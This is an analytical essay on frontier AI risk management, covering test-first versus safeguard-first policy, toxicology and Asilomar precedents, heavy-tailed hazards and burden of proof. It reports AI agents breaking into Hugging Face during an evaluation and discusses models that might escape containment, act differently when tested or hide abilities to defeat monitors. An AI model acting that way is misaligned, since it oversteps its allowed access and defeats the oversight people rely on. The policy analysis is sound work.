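A company that tests first still has an interest in the outcome, because it usually wants to release its model long before it has any results. The leading companies also set their own thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. Newman and colleagues welcomed Google's early work on safeguards for Gemini but found it "chilling" that Google alone made all of these decisions. They note that food and drug regulators do not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as check the results, and they doubt the independence of industry groups that developers fund almost entirely.

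The objection that a company can choose weak tests does not favour choosing safeguards first, because the company can choose weak safeguards just as easily. In either case, somebody independent has to be able to check the work.

### A baseline, and when to stop studying

Testing the unprotected model also provides a baseline for judging the safeguards. When red-teamers get a complete attack plan from the protected model in 2% of attempts, the safeguards work well if the rate without them is 60%, but do nothing if it is also 2%.

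Measuring a model both with and without a safeguard shows what difference the safeguard makes, but the unprotected measurement doesn't always have to come first. Evaluators can often switch off a filter later and test the model without it. Removing dangerous material from the training data is much harder to undo, so a developer that wants a baseline for that safeguard has to plan the comparison before training.

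Anyone who insists on measuring the hazard first also has to say when measurement will end, because assessments can take years. The National Research Council found that some major chemical assessments took the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more than 10 years. The EPA had been working on its assessment of trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010.

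One problem with measuring first is that science has no natural stopping point. The National Research Council explains that scientists learn to wait for replication and peer review, and to avoid announcing an effect that isn't there. These habits protect scientific knowledge, but people may remain exposed to the hazard while scientists wait. Critics can also call an agency's decision "unscientific" if the agency makes it before the debate has ended.

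Who gains from the delay depends on whether the product can be sold during the study. A chemical's manufacturer has a reason to ask for more research if the chemical stays on sale until the assessment ends, but it will want a quick answer if it can't sell the chemical until then. OpenAI was ready to settle Astra's cyber classification but not its biology classification, which fits this pattern.

### Starting from the available options

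Risk assessors disagree about whether measurement should come first. The Red Book did not specify the order of every step in an agency's decision, and many people took its distinction between assessment and management to mean that assessors should not know which decision they were informing. In *Science and Decisions*, the National Research Council called this a misinterpretation. It proposed that when EPA sees a sign of danger, the agency should first ask how it could respond, then design the assessment to compare those options, usually including doing nothing.

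An assessor following the older practice would start by estimating how many workers in the benzene workshop will develop leukaemia. Under the 2009 framework, the assessor would first list what the workshop could do, such as covering the trays, improving ventilation or switching to another solvent, and then estimate the effects of each. The comparison might show that the cheapest substitute causes nerve damage, which a study of benzene alone would miss.

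The framework also helps developers avoid mistaking an average loss for the size of the hazard. In the worked example, the loss under light safeguards will be either 100 or nothing, with an expected value of 20. A medium safeguard chosen to match that average could be too weak in the first case and unnecessary in the second. The National Research Council would have assessors report both possibilities, with their probabilities and the best option for each.

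Adam Finkel proposed a similar method, solution-focused risk assessment, in 2011. *Solution Focused Risk Assessment and Emerging Technologies* describes it as analysing the good and bad consequences of what people could do about a problem, rather than only the harm from what they are doing now. *A solution focused comparative risk assessment* uses the method to compare a mosquito genetically engineered by the company Oxitec with its conventional competitors. *Exploring the 'solution space' is key* recommends the same approach for chemical pollution in rivers and lakes, where regulators can consider ways to prevent or remove the pollution at an early stage.

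The options for an AI model might include public release with filters, access only for vetted organisations, and no release. Evaluators would then concentrate on results that help the developer choose between them. They might test whether a novice who gets past the filters could complete an attack, because if so, the developer should probably restrict access.

Defenders of strict separation worry that assessors who know which option their managers prefer will adjust the results to suit it. The National Research Council takes this worry seriously but replies that managers who don't tell analysts their preference can still order them to make a risk look smaller. Its framework keeps assessment and decision as separate jobs and calls for clear roles, more openness about assumptions and yearly independent reviews of selected decisions.

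Others might object that comparing many options takes more analysis and so causes more delay. The National Research Council answers that once assessors have built a model to evaluate one option properly, evaluating the others should take little extra time. It adds that if the results are too uncertain to separate the options by risk, managers can decide on other grounds, such as cost, or commission further research. The suggestion of further research is unconvincing, because further research made the trichloroethylene assessment last for decades.

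An assessment that starts from the options can also miss the best one if nobody lists it. A company that considers only different ways to release a model will not learn that it should hold the model back. The National Research Council admits that managers could manipulate the list of options. It wants the public to have a way to suggest options, and EPA to respond to each one in writing.

Evaluators have to plan each pre-deployment assessment of a frontier AI model around the decision it will inform, because the field has no settled rules on which data they need or what would justify deployment. US regulators have long had such rules for approving new pesticides, so the National Research Council saw no need to change that process.

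### Karnofsky's case for acting on immature science

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that anyone could finish measuring the risks of AI in time. Nuclear regulators can estimate the risk of an accident because they concentrate on the limited set of failures that could damage the reactor core. Drug regulators generally require studies of effects on health indicators chosen in advance. The possible harms from AI are much broader and less well defined.

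To measure the risk of AI-assisted weapons, for example, an assessor would need to know which attackers a system could help, with which weapons, at which stages and by how much. When Karnofsky wrote, there had been no incidents of this kind and there were no clearly dangerous systems to study. Karnofsky therefore argued that thorough, quantified answers may be impossible to get until such systems exist, and by then the risk may already be significant.

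Karnofsky finds it unattractive either to halt AI development or to leave it unregulated until risk management matures, because that could take decades. He would rather companies treat their safety policies as they treat new products, releasing a rough version, finding its faults and improving it. He thinks critics should pay less attention to the policies' lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Because governments can't revise laws as easily, he suggests laws that require companies to publish their risk management practices, perhaps with outside audits, but leave the details to the companies.

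Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He asks outsiders to be patient with vague promises, which suits both companies. This conflict of interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but not to reject it.

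Research since 2024 supports part of the argument. Righetti and Murray's group both estimated misuse risk numerically in 2025, but their experts disagreed so widely that the estimates can rarely settle a decision. Astra also fits Karnofsky's prediction, because OpenAI obtained strong evidence of Critical cyber capability only after building a model that had it. However, a developer can choose safeguards without fully quantifying the risk. The laboratory trial with novices measured one factor directly, and even a test that misses 30% of severe hazards can give good reason to add protection.

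Karnofsky's advice on judging companies has worked less well. Companies have revised their policies repeatedly, as he hoped, but one revision removed Anthropic's promise to pause, so counting revisions is a poor way for outsiders to judge whether risk management is improving. They would learn more by asking whether each revision makes the company's next decision easier to check.

Six months after Karnofsky, Newman and colleagues argued that models were already approaching the companies' own thresholds and that safeguards were often not robust enough to be the only defence. They concluded that a company's response plan should include refusing to release the model, and they recommended safety margins in the thresholds to allow for uncertainty. Their approach relies less on rapid improvement than Karnofsky's, but a company can refuse releases consistently only if someone has defined what risk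 is intolerable.

Karnofsky treats early safeguards and measurement as compatible. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks a frontier company can reduce risk both by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt and by gathering data on what advanced AI can do.

### Ways to combine testing and protection

A developer can save time by building safeguards while it runs the tests, as Google did for Gemini, but it may build safeguards it doesn't need. Having built them also changes the later decision. In the worked example with a loss of 100, suppose that 4 of the heavy safeguards' cost of 10 goes on building them and 6 on running them, including the nuisance to users. After a reassuring result from the imperfect test, the expected loss without the safeguards is still about 7. If the developer has already built them, it should use them, because leaving them off would save only 6. If it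 had tested first, it would have been right to do without them, because that would have saved the full 10.

Alternatively, the developer can start with heavy safeguards and relax them if the evidence is good enough. Suppose the costs and the chance of harm in the original example are spread evenly over 10 months, and the test takes the first month. During that month, heavy safeguards cost 1 and light ones have an expected loss of 2. Using the test result to choose safeguards for the other nine months has an expected cost of 0.9 × 7.4, or about 6.7. The total is about 7.7 with heavy safeguards during the test and 8.7 with light ones, compared with 10 for heavy safeguards throughout.

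The National Research Council similarly advises EPA to keep its defaults, the standard assumptions it uses when it lacks data on a particular chemical, unless the evidence meets a clear standard for departing from them. Long arguments over whether the data were good enough caused much of the delay in past assessments. An AI developer could avoid such arguments by writing down, before testing, which results would allow it to relax a safeguard. Otherwise a temporary safeguard may become permanent, or the developer may drop it when a competitor releases a new model.

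The developer can also choose its tests according to the decisions they could change. The National Research Council imagines a regulator deciding whether to ban a nearly obsolete technology. A small survey of how many businesses still use it could be worth more to that regulator than a large, well-designed scientific study, if the survey could change the decision and the study could not. Similarly, a developer that will protect its model weights whatever the tests show does not need to delay that work to measure what a thief could do with them.

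A serious weakness of this method is that evaluators who run only tests that inform known decisions will miss hazards that nobody expected. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber skills, they revealed behaviour that the evaluation was not designed to measure. Some open-ended testing is therefore worth doing even if nobody can yet name the decision it will affect.

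Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success, instead of relying on one best estimate. The method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

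The worked example shows how this could help a developer that doesn't know whether the loss would be 100 or 1,000. If the loss would be 100, a developer that keeps heavy safeguards is worse off by 2.6 on average than one that follows the imperfect test. If the loss would be 1,000, a developer that follows the test is worse off by 51.4 on average than one that keeps the safeguards.

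## Hazards whose upper limit cannot be established

In the worked example, the best choice of safeguards depended on whether the possible loss was 100 or 1,000. A developer that can't say whether the loss would be 100, 1,000 or a million can't finish the calculation. It faces a hard-to-bound hazard, meaning that nobody can give a credible upper limit on the hazard's likelihood or severity.

Every hazard has trivial upper limits, because no probability can exceed 100% and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. But these limits are too loose to help anyone decide whether to improve a filter or cancel a release.

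### Why some hazards resist bounding

Sometimes nobody knows how likely a harm is. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, and distinguished it from risk, where people can assign probabilities. Cass Sunstein's *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* applies the distinction to regulation. It describes people who know that an action could have any of five bad outcomes but know little or nothing about the probability of each, and it suggests that AI may present problems of this kind.

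Some kinds of harm also have no typical size. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) compares body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Wealth has a heavy tail (also called a fat tail), meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough for a single one to dominate the total.

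Finally, a threat model includes only the paths to harm that somebody has thought of. One that covered only criminals and spies would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The main difficulty with biological weapons is the heavy tail. Biologists know the main stages of making and releasing a pathogen, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that evaluators can measure some of them. The chance of an epidemic is also uncertain, but Righetti's reviewers disagreed about it less than about the expected deaths.

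Autonomous cyber attacks are easier to bound, because organisations report many attacks and can often restore what they lose. But most recorded attacks were carried out by human criminals, so the records are of little help in estimating how often a model would start an attack by itself. Severity also becomes heavy-tailed if thousands of organisations depend on the same flawed software.

Loss of control over AI systems is the hardest of these hazards to bound, because all three difficulties apply. There is no record of severe cases from which to estimate a probability. The harm could be anything from a deleted database to a permanent loss of human control. A capable model might also find paths to harm that its developers never considered, including ways around their safeguards.

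### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

A developer may still produce a very low estimate of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an estimate should often fail to reassure. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. The actual chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

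P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose the argument gives a chance of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. These numbers are invented. The total is then

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001,

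or about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the chance in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation until the report gave one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 10 million.

A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably an underestimate that favors the developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also discuss the safety report for a particle collider in New York, which critics feared might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One estimate behind the report took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

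The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had pointed out that the Earth had survived constant natural collisions of the same kind. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still found a very low risk.

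Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied much of the energy. AI evaluators can make similar errors. Their threat model may omit a path to harm, their scoring software may have a bug, or they may wrongly assume that an AI system that fails a test was unable to pass it.

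A good objection to the method in general is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. This doesn't apply when the estimate is close to zero, because almost any other value would be higher. The correction therefore matters most when a developer claims that a disaster is practically impossible, and makes little difference to an estimate such as Righetti's 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic.

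A more serious problem is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance were 1 in 10 in the example, rather than 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues accept that this value is the hardest to estimate. Their formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but it can't supply a reliable replacement.

Independent arguments for safety help because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes could survive and quickly consume the Earth, natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer might similarly argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability and that monitors would catch any attempt to use it. But these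 two arguments are less independent than they look, because a model that is good at hiding its abilities and actions could defeat both.

### Heavy tails and Weitzman's theorem

The table below shows how much depends on how quickly large disasters become rarer. In both invented cases, an event that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event 20 times less likely in the lighter-tailed case, but only 5 times less likely in the heavier-tailed case.

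| Deaths | Chance, lighter tail | Expected deaths | Chance, heavier tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1.25 | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 16 million | 0.6 | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |

Expected deaths never total more than 20 with the lighter tail, however many rows one adds, but with the heavier tail each new row contributes twice as much as the one before, until the death toll reaches the world's population. Someone who had seen only the smallest disasters could not tell which tail applied.

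Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, formalized this problem in what he called the dismal theorem. People usually have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and the true spread may be much wider than their estimate. That possibility raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes, which they might be able to treat as negligible if they knew the spread. In Weitzman's model, as disasters become more severe, their probability falls more slowly than the harm to welfare grows. Unless something limits the possible loss, there is no limit to how much a society should give up today for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future.

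Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by assuming that society puts a large but finite value on its own survival. With his main assumption about risk aversion, the share of its consumption that society should pay to remove a threat to its existence is

share = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *q* × *v*),

where *q* is the chance of the catastrophe and *v* is the value of survival as a multiple of current consumption. For a 0.5% chance and a value of 1,000, the share is 83%. If the value is 100, roughly what economists estimate for an individual life, the share is 33%, and if it is 10,000, the share is 98%. The answer is now finite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows, which was Weitzman's point.

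Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, although he considered climate change more worrying.

The main criticism came from another climate economist, Nordhaus (2010), who showed in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a heavy tail is not enough to produce the result; the tail must be *very* heavy, or people must be extremely averse to risk. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus found this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is very expensive. Later, *Testing the dismal theorem* found that two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem.

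Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include any policies. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid collisions, they should not affect the choice between policies. Similarly, the possibility of an extreme AI disaster is a reason to adopt a safeguard only if the safeguard would make the disaster less likely or less severe. A better filter on one company's chatbot, for example, does nothing about a model that escapes from a training run.

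Nordhaus's criticism seems right about infinite losses, but Weitzman's warning about arbitrary cut-offs still holds. Nordhaus suggests a useful check, using the example of how far from a geological fault people should build. Planners can work out the best distance for earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance stops changing, they can safely ignore even rarer earthquakes, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest ones. A developer could likewise recalculate which safeguards to choose for rarer and worse disasters, although it would have to guess many of the probabilities.

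### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues go further than Weitzman. They argue that when an action might irreversibly harm a whole society, its proposers should not go ahead unless they are nearly certain it is safe. This strong form of the precautionary principle depends on the idea of ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover.

A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if people keep taking it. Suppose each new frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the industry releases 50 a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

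1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

The ruin argument assumes that every release carries the same risk. If each release were half as risky as the one before, the total risk from an endless series of releases would be below 1 in 500. The argument is therefore much weaker if safeguards improve faster than the hazard grows, and stronger if they improve more slowly.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever. No finite benefit could then justify any chance of ruin. But this makes a 10% chance of ruin and a one in a billion chance equally unacceptable, so a developer could not say that reducing the first to the second was worthwhile.

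In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) makes the best-known criticism of strong precaution, which is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws protects hospitals from attackers who would use it, but also leaves hospitals with flaws the model could have found. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger at a time. He does not object to acting on a small chance of disaster, and compares doing so to buying insurance.

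Taleb and colleagues reply that they apply the principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and has a heavy tail. It doesn't apply to a pedestrian crossing the road, who risks one life, or to small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local.

This reply answers most of Sunstein's everyday examples, but it fails when both options could end in ruin. If a careful developer stops work, it might let a careless one take the lead, as Karnofsky feared. In that case, the principle offers no way to choose between stopping and continuing.

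People also have to decide which hazards could cause ruin, and experts can disagree. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops firmly in this group because engineers can spread a new gene across the world before natural selection has tested it. Weitzman, also reasoning from the history of evolution, thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely because nature has already tried countless genetic combinations.

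Sunstein's article on Knightian uncertainty considers a milder rule, maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He finds it tempting when probabilities are unknown, but sees serious problems if removing the worst case would create large new risks or sacrifice large benefits.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends precaution about AI without using infinities. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. A lack of objective probabilities for AI disasters would not remove the need to decide. The engineers who warned NASA before it lost the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also answers the objection that anyone could block anything by imagining a bad enough disaster, arguing that the probabilities people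 give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply if those probabilities, which are mostly expert judgements, deserve some trust.

### Containment at Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium could become dangerous after receiving a gene from a virus. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume them.

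*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) made containment an essential part of experimental design and matched its strength to the estimated risk. Researchers would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They would postpone the most dangerous experiments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, these guidelines became the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology.

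NIH issued its first guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. Researchers then tested the danger under containment. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment.

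Frontier AI developers can copy this sequence by keeping a model contained until they have studied it. But a model, unlike a weakened bacterium, might try to escape containment or behave differently when tested, so reassuring results from a contained model are weaker evidence. NIH could also withhold money from biology laboratories that broke its rules, and few laboratories had a product to sell. The biologists' hazard turned out to be smaller than they had feared, but that is no evidence about AI.

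### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists often have to set a safe dose for people from animal data alone. They start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. They usually divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If important studies are missing, they may divide again by up to 10.

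If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, for example, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. If nobody has studied the effects of long exposure, the limit may be 0.05.

These defaults let a regulator act before the data are complete and give the manufacturer a reason to supply what is missing. If a study shows that people are no more sensitive than rats, the regulator can reduce that factor and raise the limit. AI developers have no comparable incentive if they can release a model as long as nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

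Safety margins in capability thresholds resemble the uncertainty factors used in toxicology, but have less evidence behind them. Toxicologists have compared many chemicals across species, whereas evaluators have no large set of dangerous models on which to test whether a margin of two or ten is enough. Using a margin also assumes that a low enough dose is practically harmless. This isn't true of a pathogen that can spread from a single case, and it may not be true of a model that can copy itself or find new routes to harm. For a heavy-tailed hazard, a tenfold margin offers little protection if the worst case is a thousand times worse than expected.

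### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread unchecked.

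No mirror bacterium existed to study, so the scientists argued from what biologists already know about immunity and ecology. They thought making one would take at least a decade. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life themselves. The group did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

A very advanced AI system presents the same difficulty, because the most direct way to learn how dangerous it would be is to build it, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. But giving up mirror bacteria required little sacrifice, since nobody was selling them and few laboratories were close to making one. Biologists can also stop at a clear point, just before making a mirror cell that can reproduce. AI developers earn money from each version of their models and improve them gradually, so people can keep arguing about which version would be the first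 that is too dangerous to build.

Asilomar is the best guide of the three precedents for models that already exist, because developers can still contain and study them. The mirror-life precedent suits systems that nobody could be confident of containing. A developer that wants to follow either precedent has to decide which kind of system it is building before it starts.

### What measurement can still do

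Evaluators can raise an alarm about a hazard without knowing its upper limit. OpenAI, for example, did not need to estimate the worst damage Astra could do before designating it Critical.

Ord and colleagues suggest testing an estimate of a large risk by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. Suppose a developer expects one serious containment failure every ten years and has three in one year. If the estimate were right and the failures independent, the chance of this would be below 1 in 6,000, so the developer should abandon the estimate and everything that depends on it.

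Developers can also use measurements to rank hazards whose absolute size is unknown. If two models would give the same criminals access to the same targets, a developer can compare the models' success rates without knowing how many criminals there are. But a ranking from one kind of test may not hold in another, as the conflicting results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Evaluators can look for the weakest safeguard in a similar way. Suppose tests suggest that a model could escape from its test environment by one route in 1% of runs and by each of two other routes in 0.1%, for a total of about 1.2%. Blocking one of the less likely routes reduces the total to about 1.1%, while blocking the most likely one reduces it to about 0.2%. The developer can therefore prioritize safeguards without knowing how much damage an escape would cause, although evaluators can only test routes they know about.

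Finally, a developer can use measurements to decide when to stop. Because nobody can reliably calculate the expected harm, the conditions for stopping should depend on events that staff can observe. A developer might decide in advance to halt a training run if the model reaches the internet, or if monitors miss more than 5% of the attacks that testers plant. These limits will sometimes stop harmless work. If a software fault triggers a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a developer that makes 5,000 runs a week will have about five false alarms in that time, and its staff may start to ignore them. It therefore needs people who can investigate quickly, and a rule that the work stays paused until they finish.

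### Who should bear the burden of proof

Measurements like these don't settle who has to act when the evidence is inconclusive. Sunstein quotes two international statements with different answers. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Sunstein criticizes the stronger kind of principle.

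People disagree about AI in much the same way. Liron Shapira hosted a debate on whether to ban the development of superintelligence, in which the physicist Max Tegmark was very pessimistic about a future with "nothing like the FDA for AI". The FDA, the US drug regulator, requires manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubted that the leading companies would release a model that seemed capable of anything like overthrowing the US government.

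The events of 2026 partly support Ball. OpenAI delayed work on Astra and kept its advanced cyber functions from most users, although no law required it to. But Ball's argument is about releases, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation. A company also has to recognise that a model is dangerous before it can decide to hold it back, and OpenAI had underestimated the model involved in that break-in.

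Several recent proposals would make developers justify their work without requiring them to prove it harmless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes thorough safety documentation, modelled partly on the rules for nuclear energy and aviation software. The paper argues that without it, outsiders can't check a company's claims or establish who is liable when something goes wrong. Amodei's 2026 proposals would let regulators block work with unacceptable risks.

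Feakins and colleagues want developers to argue for a system's safety from the start of development until its retirement. They criticise frontier AI safety cases for relying too much on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of careful engineering throughout development, not only because they passed their tests. This approach suits hard-to-bound hazards better than a numerical limit does, because a developer can defend its design choices even when it can't calculate the worst case. However, they warn that a poorly made safety case can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve what the company already wanted to do.

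The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that frameworks derived from the precautionary principle don't suit generative models, and recommended regulating particular applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation works well when harm is local and regulators can learn from early cases, but badly when the first serious case could be irreversible. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, observes that interest groups back both principles in the debate over AI, and asks whether the two are incompatible.

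The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. If a developer had to show that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a billion, it could never succeed with a single argument, because the chance of a flaw in the argument would be far larger. Tegmark's side might accept such a requirement for superintelligence, even though it would amount to a ban, but it would be hard to defend for a model only slightly more capable than those already on sale. If critics instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would need access and computing power that only the developer has, and the proof might come too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

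For existing models, the toxicologists' arrangement seems the fairest. The developer keeps strict default safeguards until it can justify relaxing them, so it has to pay for the missing research but doesn't have to prove something that can't be proved. Somebody other than the developer would have to set the standard of evidence, and for loss of control nobody yet knows what evidence should be enough.
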